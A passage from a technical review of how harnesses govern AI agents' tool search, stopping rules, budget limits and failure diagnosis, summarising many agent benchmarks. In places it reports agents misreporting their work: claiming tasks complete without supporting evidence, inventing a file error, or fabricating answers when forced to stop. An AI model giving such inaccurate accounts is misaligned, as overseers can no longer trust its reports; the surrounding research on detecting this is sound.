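Mazhar and colleagues attribute these gains to branching. But on the full PlanBench-XL benchmark, where it had to search for tools, BRIA with GPT-6 Luna branched on only 24.5% of tasks. Unless it branched far more often in this test, branching can't explain the whole 40-point gain. The instruction to call a displayed tool even for an intermediate value may have helped, because the standard agent tended to give up early. When GPT-6 Luna had only the needed tools, it failed 18 tasks, and in 15 of them it wrongly concluded that no available tool could complete the chain. Strict alternation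 would not prevent this failure, because the agent may finish at any time.

The full-benchmark results suggest that finding the tools was the main obstacle. BRIA solved 24.2% of the 327 PlanBench-XL tasks, close to its result on the sample. Its searches found 57.0% of the needed tools, compared with 44.0% for MCP-Zero, and produced a complete route on 83 tasks, compared with 68. BRIA solved 81.9% of those 83 tasks. It never had a complete route on the other 244, so a rule that only reduced the number of searches would not have helped with most failures.

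### Searching again after new results

*DeepAgent* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tests searching during a task more directly. Its agent can think, search for tools, call them and compress its history in any order. On four benchmarks with between 40 and more than 16,000 tools, the agent's average success rate was 52.6% when it searched for tools itself during the task and 42.0% when it was given tools retrieved beforehand.

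DeepAgent's training included searching for tools, which could have favoured alternating search with execution, but two simpler agents without that training also improved. A ReAct agent's score rose from 22.4% to 28.0%, and the score of an agent that writes a plan before acting rose from 24.2% to 28.5%. DeepAgent's largest gain, from 34% to 55%, came on a film database with only 54 tools, so the benefit was not limited to huge catalogues.

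An agent that searches for itself can also write better queries and more of them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search timing. It also doesn't support a ban on consecutive searches, since DeepAgent was free to make them.

In FitText's own evaluation, Zheng and colleagues looked at tasks in which GPT-5.4 mini had first picked a wrong tool. In one group of tasks that needed several tools, the correct tool was among the top five search results in about 7% of cases when the agent had searched only once. With later searches, it appeared in 44% to 83% of cases, depending on the version of FitText. In a second group, the figure rose from about 23% to between 65% and 80%. The first choice was wrong about equally often with every method, so the benefit came from recovering after a wrong choice.

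Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ToolOmni*, trained a model with four billion parameters to finish all its searches and fix a list of tools before running any of them. On ToolBench, it solved 54.13% of the tasks, 10.8 percentage points more than the best competing system. When the researchers gave it the correct tools, it solved 54.70%, so being unable to search during execution seems to have lowered its score very little.

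These tasks were short, averaging 2.47 tool calls. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed order limits the agent on complex tasks, where intermediate results can reveal the need for another tool. The refund task is one such task, although an agent might still find its tools beforehand by working backwards.

### Searching twice in a row

ToolOmni averaged 3.02 searches per task, all before the first execution. Under strict alternation, the harness would have blocked about two of them. When Huang and colleagues limited the agent to one search, its score for ranking the right tools near the top fell from 76.8 to about 72.3. They did not report how this affected the share of tasks solved.

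In tests by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-5.4 mini solved 62.1% of 765 tasks when it wrote one tool description and searched with it once, and 70.7% when it refined the description over several searches. The strongest version of FitText, which develops a group of competing descriptions, solved 84.3%. The first refinement brought most of the benefit of refining a single description, which supports allowing one more search before an execution. However, the versions may also have differed in how often they searched later in the task, so the 8.6-point gain from refinement may not come entirely from consecutive searching.

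The original PlanBench-XL tests show how often models choose to search when nothing restricts them. At each turn, the agent could search, call a tool or answer, with a limit of 100 turns. These results are not comparable with BRIA's because the search method and scoring were different.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average turns | Searches per tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | 19.6 | 1.59 |
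| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63.1% | 31.4 | 2.80 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.2% | 57.9 | 10.44 |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.9% | 22.9 | 2.70 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 19.0% | 19.1 | 2.22 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8% | 12.0 | 1.59 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.9% | 35.7 | 0.09 |

Strict alternation allows at most one more search than executions. The averages for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most successful model, imply roughly 11 searches and 7 executions per task, so the rule would have blocked at least three of those searches. The model must have often searched twice in a row, though it might have managed without doing so. The ratio of searches to executions alone is a poor predictor of success, since Qwen3-32B had the same ratio and solved almost nothing.

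A limit on searches looks most promising for Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 90.8% of its failures, it kept searching without making a decisive call, and its failed runs averaged 29.1 searches per call. A limit would probably not have helped GPT-5.4, which ended 77.3% of its failures by stating that it couldn't find the answer, although it was told in the prompt that every task was solvable.

Liu and colleagues also examined calls in failed runs that brought the agent no closer to an answer. For 78.0% of these calls, the agent had already found a tool that would have helped. This supports BRIA's instruction to check the displayed tools first, but the agent still has to recognise the right one. Of the unhelpful calls, 74.1% used recently found tools. When a useful tool was available, the agent had found it more than two searches earlier in 44.7% of cases. Strict alternation lets an agent use an older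 tool, but pressure to act straight after a search could reinforce this preference for new ones.

More searching also helped most models only a little. In a version of the benchmark with some tools disabled, the researchers told agents to keep exploring whenever they tried to finish with a wrong answer, up to five times. Most models improved by less than five percentage points.

Excessive searching can also result from poor record-keeping. *Harness-1* (2026) describes a search agent whose harness records the agent's working state. The researchers removed one part of this record at a time and examined the questions that the agent could then no longer answer. On those questions, the share of actions spent on searching rose by 3 to 7 percentage points, while reading and verifying fell to between a half and a sixth of their previous levels. The average effect across all questions is probably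 smaller, because this sample included only failures caused by the removal. A better record of progress might still reduce searching without a rule against it.

### Trying tools before choosing one

Even under strict alternation, an agent could try several candidates before settling on one. The system in *GRETEL* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) does this. For each tool found, a model writes a call and the system runs it in an isolated environment. A model then reranks all the tools using the results. On ToolBench, the pass rate for the first ten results, a strict measure of whether they contain working tools for the task, rose from 0.690 to 0.826.

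Real execution contributed little to this improvement. On a subset of 10,000 requests, the pass rate for the first five results was 0.525 with the original ranking and 0.581 after a model reordered the tools without running them. Real trials raised it only to 0.585, and they lowered the pass rate for the first three results from 0.466 to 0.452. The full system reached 0.629 for the first five by having a model invent a plausible response whenever a real call failed. An invented response can indicate what a tool is meant to do, but not whether it works.

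The main results also contain an error. They give a higher recall for the first five tools (0.883) than for the first ten (0.867), which is impossible for a single ranking.

The trials are better evidence of the risk of forcing a call. Only 15% of the candidates ranked in the top five worked. The model could not write a valid call for 42%, another 25% returned empty or irrelevant results, and 18% produced errors. An agent that chose carefully would do better than one that tried every candidate, but many plausible search results would still fail.

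Predicting the outcome of a call is an alternative that uses fewer resources. In *Lookahead-R*, Wu, Guo and Li (2026) trained a model to estimate whether a tool would succeed, how long it would take and how useful its result would be. On 1,000 requests that each needed one tool, the system succeeded 78.5% of the time. Without the prediction of success or failure, this fell to 61.5%, and the share of selected tools that produced errors rose from 4.1% to 28.3%. The experiment tested the ranking of tools, not alternation. But if an agent can predict that every tool it has found will fail, searching again makes more sense than calling one of them, and strict alternation would prevent that.

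## Limits and stopping rules enforced outside the model

A model that is stuck may never send the final message that normally ends a run, whatever order it searches and acts in. The harness can end the run instead, either at a fixed limit or when the results suggest that more steps won't help. Researchers have tested such stopping rules much more directly than strict alternation between searching and acting.

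### Limits on turns, calls, time and cost

A hard limit requires no judgement about what the agent is doing. Most agent frameworks offer one, such as `max_iterations` in LangChain, `max_iter` in CrewAI, the recursion limit in LangGraph, and `max_turns` in OpenAI's Agents SDK, which raises an error when a run exceeds the limit.

A limit on turns controls cost only loosely, because every model call resends the history. In the earlier example of a prompt that grows by 1,000 tokens a step, doubling the limit from 100 calls to 200 multiplies the worst-case token use by about 3.7. A single slow tool can also take an hour without adding a turn. *SearchOS-V1* combines several limits into one measure of budget pressure:

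ρ = max(n/N, s/S, τ/T)

Here n, s and τ are the iterations, searches and time used so far, and N, S and T are their limits. The harness uses ρ when determining whether to let the agent continue, correct it or stop it. An operator could add a fourth fraction for money spent.

Liu and Zhu estimated how many correct answers a cap on searches would lose. For each correct run, they checked when the agent first found a document sufficient for the answer. A cap of 20 searches would keep 86% to 92% of an agent's correct answers, depending on the agent, and a cap of 40 would keep 97.0% to 99.8%. These figures are upper bounds because they assume that an agent cut off early would still give the same answer. The median run used 14 to 33 searches, depending on the agent. A hard limit is therefore safest well above the length of a normal run, where it stops unusually long runs but saves little on the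 others.

### Loops that a limit does not cover

A program with a limit can still run forever if the limit applies to the wrong part. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents IAL-Scan, a tool that looks for "infinite agentic loops" in source code without running it. IAL-Scan maps how a project passes control between models, tools and agents, finds paths that lead back to their start, and checks whether a limit covers the whole path. It reports a path only if repeating it would incur costs or make the stored history grow.

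IAL-Scan found 340 candidate loops in 6,549 Python projects from GitHub. A language model narrowed these down to 74, and the researchers confirmed 68 by hand, in 47 projects. Those 47 are 0.7% of the projects, but this percentage is a poor estimate of how common the problem is, because IAL-Scan can't detect an agent that makes no progress for reasons that aren't visible in the code, and a confirmed loop may never have run out of control in practice.

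None of the 68 loops had a strong limit on the path that repeats. The most common kinds were retries (17), repeated tool calls (16) and conversations between several agents (14). A limit on an inner loop doesn't help if an outer loop keeps restarting it, as in this invented example:

```python
while not evaluator.approves(answer):
    answer = run_agent(task, max_turns=20)
```

Each run of the agent ends within 20 turns, but the number of runs is unlimited. If the evaluator never approves an answer, the program never ends. Allowing at most five runs would cap the total at 100 turns.

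A condition that depends on the model's output isn't a reliable limit either. In a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA, the code calls the model again whenever the response contains neither a tool call nor usable text. Before each retry, it adds a message asking for "a real output". If the model kept returning nothing, the loop would run indefinitely and the prompt would keep growing. The planner in another project, LiteRAG, requests a new plan until it can parse the response. A limit on tool calls wouldn't stop either loop, because neither needs to run a tool. The harness should also count model calls, and an agent that starts other agents should share one budget with them.

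### Reminders before the limit

A harness can prompt an agent to stop before it reaches its tool-call limit. *RADAgent* (Guo, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that processes DNA sequencing data in 16 steps, using an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters. The harness allows up to 200 tool calls per step, but when it detects repeated identical calls, it prompts the model to stop using tools and write a summary.

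In the recorded runs, the harness sent this reminder 14 times, and the loop ended in 12 cases. Eight of those 12 steps succeeded and four failed. In the other two cases, the agent continued to the 200-call limit. The researchers didn't compare these results with real runs without reminders, so some of the 12 loops might have ended anyway. They did run a controlled test with simple programs in place of the model. One was written to stop when reminded and did so, and the other was written to ignore reminders and ran to the limit. This confirms that the harness works as designed, but the test didn't measure whether models stop when reminded.

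The harness also checks the output files itself. Across 169 step executions, it overruled the model's report 15 times because the files were valid. In six of these cases, the agent had used all 200 calls although the work was already complete. When an agent reaches a limit, the harness should therefore check the results before recording a failure. The check must be reliable, however. This one looks mainly at whether files exist and have the right structure, and it caught only 39 of 87 faults that Guo and colleagues planted.

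### Do agents stop when a source keeps failing?

Identical calls are easy to detect, but an agent can also keep rewording its queries to a source that returns nothing useful. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* tests whether agents recognise this and whether they act on it. The researchers used HotpotQA questions, each with its own knowledge base of ten paragraphs, two of which contain the supporting facts. An agent could search, look up a keyword or give its answer, and could take at most eight actions in total.

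The researchers made the source fail by replacing a result with a paragraph from another question's knowledge base. They used six patterns:

- The source never failed.
- It always failed.
- It failed for the first one, two or three results and then recovered (three patterns).
- It worked for two results and then failed.

An agent does poorly if it gives up at the first bad result from a source that later recovers, or if it never gives up on one that doesn't. The success rates below are averages over the six patterns.

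After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the agent in the copy whether the result was useful, so the question could not influence its next action in the original. Every model whose judgements they recorded called a failing source's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Most models called a paragraph with supporting facts useful 77% to 98% of the time when they first retrieved it, so they were not simply calling everything useless. Qwen2.5-7B called such paragraphs useful only 57% of the time.

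The agents rarely acted on these judgements. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered one of them. When the harness forced it to answer, it was right on 114. Of the other two agents, Search-R1, a model trained to search, answered 18%, and Claude Sonnet 5 answered roughly half.

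An agent that answers after five useless results may simply have reached the step at which it always answers. The researchers therefore compared decisions at the same step t:

Δ = P(answer | all t results judged useless) − P(answer | latest result judged useless, an earlier one useful)

They pooled this difference over decisions made after three to six results, excluding the final action. The resulting score is zero for an agent that stops at a fixed step or at the deadline, and positive for one that stops because useless results have accumulated. A negative score can be reasonable, since an agent that found something useful earlier has more reason to answer. They allowed for this in a separate statistical analysis, and the three smaller open models still showed no increase in the chance of answering as useless results accumulated.

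### Telling the agent more

The agents may have lacked information, so the researchers compared several additions to the prompt with enforcement. The table gives the success rates of the four open models in percent and the range of Δ across the models.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 19.2 | 26.3 | 44.8 | 50.9 | −0.11 to −0.02 |
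| Permission to answer from memory | 21.3 | 26.9 | 42.3 | 51.7 | −0.32 to +0.01 |
| Stated budget with a countdown | 32.8 | 31.2 | 46.4 | 58.1 | −0.20 to 0.00 |
| Budget and a stated price per call | 32.6 | 31.7 | 45.8 | 57.5 | −0.19 to +0.09 |
| Stopping rule in the prompt | 20.6 | 26.7 | 43.9 | 52.6 | −0.31 to +0.09 |
| Visible count of useless results | 36.0 | 26.6 | 42.6 | Not tested | −0.24 to −0.14 |
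| Enforced rule | 23.7 | 32.8 | 47.4 | 57.2 | +0.33 to +0.37 |
| Stated budget and enforced rule | 37.5 | 33.7 | 47.8 | 57.8 | +0.19 to +0.27 |

Allowing Qwen3-8B to answer from memory made it stop too early. On 55% of questions where the source would have recovered after three failures, the model answered before seeing any real results. Turning on reasoning mode had a similar effect on Qwen3-32B. When the source was failing, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 97% of questions with reasoning on, compared with 11% with reasoning off.

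The prompt told agents to answer after five useless results in a row. Only Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B followed this rule, and only partly. Showing agents a count of useless results, which was meant to help those that lose track, did not make them stop at five. Qwen2.5-7B did much better with the count because the model was quicker to give any answer at all.

Stating a budget in the prompt raised success as much as the enforced rule did in three models, and more in Qwen2.5-7B. But with a budget of eight actions, when a source was failing, the three smaller models gave most of their answers on the last action. Doubling the budget to sixteen moved the typical answer to the sixteenth action. Those models then made 12 to 14 calls per question to the failing source, compared with 3 to 6 under the enforced rule, and the extra calls did not improve success. This may not matter to an operator if calls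 are free and the deadline is short. With paid or slow tools, it can matter because an agent given a budget in the prompt may use all of it.

### Enforcing the stop

Under the enforced rule, the harness counts consecutive results that the agent judged useless. After five, it allows the agent only to answer. The positive Δ follows from this design, so the important question is whether success improves.

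The rule helped Claude Haiku 4.5 and all four open models. Haiku's average success rose from 50.1% to 59.8%. Most of that gain came from questions whose source always failed, where success rose from zero to 38.0%. Where the source recovered after three failures, Haiku's success was 57.7% with the rule and 59.0% without it. The results held on 300 new questions, and the gains were larger on a fact-checking task, where a guess is right half the time.

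Claude Sonnet 5's average success rose only from 63.2% to 65.3% on 100 questions, and the increase was not statistically significant. Sonnet 5 was the only model that, without help, became more likely to answer as failures continued. Newer models may therefore need this rule less, although Sonnet 5 still used up its budget on 45% of the questions where the rule took effect.

Part of the stopping rule's benefit comes from forcing the agent to stop, even when the trigger is random. In a control, the harness replaced the agent's judgements with a signal that randomly marked results useless as often as the agent did. Stopping on the agent's own judgements scored only 1.1 to 2.9 percentage points higher in the three models tested. Random stopping produced 3.4 of the rule's 4.5 points of improvement for Qwen2.5-7B, but only 0.5 of 2.6 for Qwen3-8B.

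A simple program that compared the words in each result with those in the question worked about as well as the agent's own judgement, because unrelated paragraphs are easy to spot. Another test used failures that stayed on topic, drawn from the question's own irrelevant paragraphs. The open models called these useless 84% to 97% of the time. In this test, the enforced rule raised the three smaller models' success by 7.0 to 9.3 points, while the word comparison raised it by only 1.3 to 3.3. A stated budget did better than the enforced rule in three of the four open models. It also did better when the results came from the right pages but contained none of the supporting facts.

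Haiku 4.5 had its highest success rate when the prompt stated a penalty for each call. On 200 questions, telling it that each call lost 0.05 points and a correct answer earned one point gave 66.3% success, 5.3 percentage points more than the enforced rule on the same questions. With this prompt, the model answered almost every question, largely regardless of the evidence. Enforcement is therefore not always the best way to raise success, but it has a clearer advantage in letting an operator predict when the agent will stop. Combining enforcement with a stated budget gave the highest success in the three smaller models, and it never fell below either method alone by more than the margin of five percentage points set in advance.

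The rule needs three to five extra model calls per question to collect the judgements. Some agents already write these judgements in their reasoning, where a keyword search can find them. Using this search kept success within about one point of the enforced rule for three of the four open models, but it did not work for Qwen2.5-7B, which rarely wrote a judgement. A harness could instead require the agent to fill in a judgement field in its next tool call.

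### Stopping when the answer is complete

An agent can also continue after it has everything it needs. Counting useless results is a slow way to detect this, because the harness could check the answer directly. Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoop*, added a check by a language model after each round of tool use. It receives the request, the current draft and a summary of the evidence, and the loop counts as closed when

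C = 1 if a = 1 and n = 0, and 0 otherwise

Here a is 1 if the answer is complete, and n is 1 if the agent needs another tool call. If evidence is missing, the harness lets the agent continue. If the evidence is there but the draft is incomplete, the harness has the model write the answer without further calls, because another search would add nothing and stopping immediately would lose the answer. If the answer is complete and supported, the harness ends the loop.

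The largest reductions were 88.44% in tokens and 76.85% in calls, measured against resource-heavy alternatives. The second figure refers to tool calls in the abstract but to rounds in the conclusion, so it is unclear which fell by that much. On 96 hand-labelled requests, most of them difficult, the check had a precision of 0.840 and a recall of 0.913. If these figures refer to answers it accepted as complete, about one in six acceptances was wrong on these requests.

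Zheng and colleagues also switched off this part of the system. On ToolBench, the average number of rounds rose from 3.4 to 7.43 and accuracy fell from 93.8% to 61.2%. Switching it off also removed the step that writes an answer from the collected evidence, so some of the lost accuracy may come from that. The test can't separate this from the effect of stopping.

*HALT* (2026) applies a narrower version of the same idea to information search, stopping an agent when the evidence covers the claims the question is expected to require. In controlled tests, this reduced redundant searches and largely preserved accuracy. The models tested had only three to seven billion parameters, and the effect was small in the largest.

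### Redirecting the agent before stopping it

Stopping is the wrong response when an agent has searched in only one direction. Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026), in *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*, used a controller that can let an agent continue, give it a new query or make it answer. The most useful signal was the share of retrieved documents that were new:

Novₜ = |Dₜ \ D₁:ₜ₋₁| / |Dₜ|

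Dₜ is the set of documents from search t, and D₁:ₜ₋₁ is the set from all earlier searches. The controller also checked how many of the question's criteria the agent had covered, how much its query had changed since the last one, and whether it had drifted from the question.

On BrowseComp-Plus, the controller reduced searches by an average of 14 per question across seven agents and raised accuracy by about three percentage points. Nearly half of the total reduction came from Tongyi DeepResearch, whose searches fell from 77.8 to 33.6 per question while its accuracy rose from 37.9% to 47.9%. The improvement can't be credited to stopping alone, because the controller and the component that wrote new queries both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is stronger than the models some of the agents used. The benchmark also supplied the list of criteria.

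One agent, AgentCPM-Report, had been stopping too early. With the controller, it made 18.2 searches instead of 14.4 and found 30.5% of the relevant documents instead of 18.6%. Its accuracy only rose from 11.7% to 12.0%, so the extra evidence evidently didn't help it answer much better.

Forced stops also made some searches worse. When the controller ended a search, the agents found fewer relevant documents than without it in 18% of cases and more in 35%. Liu and Zhu similarly advise against stopping every long search. In 48% to 64% of their unsuccessful runs, the agents never found a document sufficient for the answer. Ending those runs would save money, but only a better query could have led to a correct answer.

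### Guarding against stopping too early

A harness can also prevent an agent from ending a run. In *When May an Agent Stop?*, Liu (2026) proposes that an agent may report a task as complete only if it attaches a certificate linking every claim in the answer to evidence in the trace. A program must be able to recompute the claimed values from that evidence. If an agent answers that a customer has three unpaid invoices, for example, the certificate would point to the database result and the program would check that the count is three.

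In tests with deliberate faults, this method let through none of 288 unsupported completions, while a model acting as critic let through 252. The 48 test tasks were synthetic, and the method is better suited to values that a program can recompute than to judgements about a text. In a later study, the system recovered in 18 of 66 runs, and 17 of those 18 finished with a supported answer. Blocking a bad answer was therefore much easier than getting the agent to produce a good one. Liu also notes that a certificate shows that the recorded trace supports an answer, not that the answer is true. If the database is wrong, the certified answer will be wrong too.

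The opposite mistake is to leave the agent no acceptable way to give up. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) gave coding agents repair tasks that they couldn't complete, for instance because the harness denied their edits. When a task needed outside help, the agents gathered enough evidence to see this in 98.6% of runs, but used up their budget in 34.0%. Adding an `escalate_to_human` tool cut that share to 6.7%. Requests that the agents should not have made after they had the evidence fell from 3.89% to 0.68%.

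The agents were free to ignore the new tool, so adding it was not enforcement. It worked much better than most of the prompts in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, perhaps because it gave agents an option besides continuing or guessing, but the models and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. An operator can add such a tool easily, and it should be available before any rule starts to override the agent's choices.

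### Choosing the threshold

A stopping threshold depends on how often a useful source returns a useless result. Suppose there is a chance d that no search will succeed, and that otherwise each search misses with probability m. After k misses in a row, the chance that further searching is hopeless is

P(hopeless | k) = d / [d + (1 − d)mᵏ]

In the earlier tool-search example, no query works for 20% of needs, and each search for the rest has a 25% chance of missing. The chance that no query will work is therefore 50% after one miss, 80% after two and 94% after three. The next search would succeed 15% of the time after two misses and about 4% after three, so stopping after two or three misses would be sensible.

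On hard research questions, however, a search might miss 80% of the time even when the answer is available. After five misses, there is only a 43% chance that the answer is unavailable. The next search still has an 11% chance of success, which may well justify one more call. Real misses are not independent, so these numbers only illustrate why one threshold can't suit every source.

The threshold of five in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* came from 100 separate development questions, in which sources recovered after at most three failures. When the researchers made the source recover after five failures, the rule forced an answer just before the first useful result, which lowered success by 21.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 13.7 points for Qwen3-32B compared with no rule. An operator should therefore look in old traces for the longest runs of useless results that still ended in success, and set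 the threshold above most of them.

### From information search to tool search

None of these experiments tested a rule for ending tool searches. The closest evidence is a variant of *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* in which agents had a second search tool that always worked. The prompt described this tool as slower and more expensive, and suggested using it when the first wasn't useful. When the first tool failed throughout, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B usually switched early, but by the fourth action Qwen2.5-7B had switched on only 49% of questions and Llama-3.1-8B on 17%. When the harness disabled the failing tool after five useless results, average success rose by 5.4 points for Llama and 1.6 for Qwen3-8B, with no clear gain for the other two. A harness can help some agents abandon a bad tool, but these agents already had both tools in view and didn't have to search for them.

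Some of the stopping signals should carry over well to tool search. A harness that compares candidate lists between searches already has one of them, the share of candidates that are new. It can also adapt the stall test in *SearchOS-V1*, which flags an agent when neither its evidence nor its coverage of the task has grown over a set number of steps. For tools, the test would flag an agent after several steps with no new candidate and no new execution result. The harness can run both checks without relying on a model's judgment.

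Using the agent's own judgement to decide when to stop is riskier. A paragraph about the wrong subject is clearly useless, but an agent that wants a final value may wrongly dismiss a tool that supplies only an intermediate one. In tests by Mazhar and colleagues, GPT-6 Luna sometimes dismissed a set of tools that contained everything it needed. A stopping rule based on such judgements would end runs that could have succeeded.

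What the agent does after the stop matters even more. Much of the gain on failing sources came from the models remembering answers to HotpotQA questions, which are about facts in Wikipedia. But a model needs a tool to count a customer's unpaid invoices or send an email, and if the harness forces an answer when the agent hasn't found one, the model may make something up. After a fruitless tool search, the harness should block further searches but still let the agent run a tool it has already loaded, ask the user, or report that it found no suitable tool.

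## Using the records to diagnose failures and test a rule

When an agent reports finding no suitable tool, the catalogue may lack one or the search may have missed one. The operator needs to add a tool in the first case and improve the search or the tool's description in the second. Selection records let a reviewer tell these failures apart, and they supply most of the counts needed to test whether a new rule helps.

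### Finding where the run went wrong

The reviewer should first rule out a defective task. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Hu, Shukla and Huang point out that a coding agent can fail a benchmark because of an ambiguous specification, an unreliable test or a broken environment. In such cases the agent may have made no mistake.

If the task was sound, the reviewer looks for the first step that made failure likely. Researchers define this step in different ways. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, use a counterfactual definition that goes back to an earlier benchmark, Who&When. Keep the history before step t, replace the agent's action at step t with a correct one, and let the agent continue. If the new run τ̃ₜ succeeds, step t was decisive, and the root cause is the earliest such step:

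t* = min{t : Z(τ̃ₜ) = 1}

Here Z is 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) instead mark every failure in the trace, then pick the earliest one from which the agent does not recover. *SearchAuditor* (2026) tells its reviewers to choose the step that set the agent on the wrong path, even if the agent could have recovered later.

The definition of a critical failure can change which step is identified as one. In one Who&When trace, the annotators blamed an early error by the coordinating agent. Barke and colleagues found that this agent recovered by handing the work from a web-browsing agent to a file-reading one, so they placed the critical failure later, where the agent invented a file error.

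If the environment can be reset, replaying a run can show whether a suspect step led to the failure more reliably than reading the record can. If the agent succeeds in 16 of 20 replays that start just before the step but in only 3 of 20 that start just after it, the step made failure likely. A single successful replay would be weak evidence, because the agent may have succeeded by luck.

Mistakes that follow the first one should be labeled too. The reviewers in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) gave each of 263 failures one primary label for the earliest mistake that the evidence supported, and secondary labels for separate problems such as poor checking. An agent that picks the wrong tool and then never checks the result has two faults, and correcting only the tool choice would not fix the missing check.

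### Five questions about the tool

Suppose an agent tells a customer that she has no unpaid invoices when she has three. The tool `billing.list_invoices` would have given the right answer. The reviewer can go through the questions below in order and stop at the first "yes".

| Question | Field that settles it | Evidence in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Was the tool absent from the catalogue? | The stored catalogue snapshot | It lists neither this tool nor an equivalent |
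| Did the search miss it? | The candidates and the tools loaded earlier | The snapshot lists the tool, but neither of these fields does |
| Did the agent see it and choose another? | The chosen tool | The candidates include it, but the agent chose `crm.get_account` |
| Did the agent call it wrongly? | The arguments and their origin | The call has customer 4471 instead of 4417 |
| Did it return a bad result? | The result, compared with the outside system | A correct call returned an empty list, but the database has three invoices |

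Answering the second question requires checking permissions, because the harness may have deliberately left the tool out of the candidates. If the omission was not deliberate, the query shows whether the agent searched for the wrong thing or the index failed to match a good request.

Many logs don't show whether an agent rejected a tool or never saw it. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues object that existing benchmarks for diagnosing agents record only outputs and omit the inputs that developers use when debugging. The list of candidate tools is one of those inputs. *RoboQuest* (2026) applies the same distinction to robots. Its software logs the camera views that the model received. When an agent doesn't notice an error, the software classifies the failure as a wrong decision if those views contained the deciding evidence, and as missing evidence if they didn't.

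The fourth question can lead a reviewer to blame the model wrongly, because other software may alter a call on its way to the tool. In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026), human reviewers attributed 56 of 102 failures to the path the call took to the tool. An AI judge that read each trace as a whole attributed 97 of the 102 to the model. A reviewer should therefore compare the call the model wrote with the call the gateway dispatched.

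If all five answers are "no", the agent probably had a correct result and misread it. Such misreadings seem to be common. Barke and colleagues' percentages imply that misread tool output was the critical failure in 52 of their 170 traces. A missing tool accounted for six, a system fault for eight and an invalid call for one. None of their nine categories covers a tool that the search missed or the agent passed over, so these numbers don't show how often that happens with large catalogues. The evidence of a misreading is in the steps after the call, and the selection record doesn't cover those steps.

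### How well people locate failures

Reading traces by hand is slow. Barke and colleagues' annotators spent an average of 20 to 24 minutes on each trace, and 62.5 hours in total. Three of them independently labelled 30 of the traces, and their labels agreed with a mean κ of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

The critical step in a failed run is harder to identify in a long trace. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), annotators marked the critical step in 486 failed runs. Their agreement was 0.91 on customer-service traces, which averaged 29 steps, and 0.67 on coding traces, which averaged 120.

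Annotators can also agree on which step to blame when no single step was fatal. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a check of 596 failed runs. After each step, software tested whether the correct remaining actions could still produce the required final state. Only 66 runs had a fatal step, after which this was no longer possible. In the other 530, the agent apparently could still have completed the task when it stopped. Fatal steps occurred in 36.4% of the failed airline runs and 2.3% of the failed retail runs.

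On the retail tasks, a rule that looked only at a step's position could reach an accuracy as high as 96.4%. On the runs with a verifiable fatal step, such rules reached 44.2%, against 42.5% for random guessing. Some of a diagnostic tool's apparent skill may therefore come from learning where annotators tend to put the label. If no step was fatal, a reviewer should describe what happened, such as "the agent stopped before issuing the refund", rather than blame one call.

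### How well models locate failures

An AI judge is much cheaper. Barke and colleagues gave GPT-5 each failed trace and asked for the critical step and the type of failure. They then added a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each type of failure and a log of broken constraints. A model derives these constraints from the tool schemas, any written policy and the trace so far. For example, after an agent reported 11 available T-shirt options, the system wrote a constraint that recounted them from the tool's output and found a different number.

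The table shows how often the judge named exactly the right step, for the version of the system that writes new constraints at each step.

| Source of the traces | Median steps | Judge alone | With checklist and constraint log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 36 | 29.9% | 39.3% |
| Cloud incidents | 3 | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Web and file tasks | 33 | 32.6% | 35.6% |
| Mixed tasks from earlier benchmarks | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

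The best result in each row ranges from 36.4% to 82.5%. On the cloud incidents, the best result came from the checklist without the constraint log. The judge alone cost $0.05 per trace, and a cheaper version of the full system, which writes its constraints in one pass, cost $0.18.

A broken constraint can be a symptom of an earlier error. In one run, an agent wrongly believed that it had downloaded a PDF and based its plan on it. The constraint log drew the judge's attention to a safety filter that blocked the agent at step 51, and the judge blamed the filter rather than the earlier error.

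Models newer than GPT-5 also struggle. Jin and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna on several benchmarks, having it either read the whole trace at once or judge it step by step. The last column gives the results for ReCast, a small network trained to pick out the root cause from another model's internal activations as that model reads the trace.

| Benchmark | Random guess | GPT-5.6 Luna, whole trace | GPT-5.6 Luna, step by step | ReCast |
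|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, handcrafted agents | 5.8% | 18.4% | 19.0% | 33.3% |
| Who&When, generated agents | 16.4% | 27.4% | 32.0% | 45.4% |
| Who&When Pro, text tasks | 25.7% | 33.3% | 63.6% | 91.4% |

Scores on Who&When Pro are much higher, probably in part because of how it was built. In *Who&When Pro*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) replayed the beginning of a successful run exactly and then injected an error, which produced 12,326 failed traces in which the faulty step is known for certain. The dataset's page, *whowhen pro*, lists 17 types of error, including a wrong tool parameter and repetitive looping. An error inserted into an otherwise good run may stand out more than one the agent made itself. The high score for random guessing also suggests that many traces have only a few candidate steps. ReCast was also trained on other traces from the same benchmark, so it may have learned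 to recognise the injected errors.

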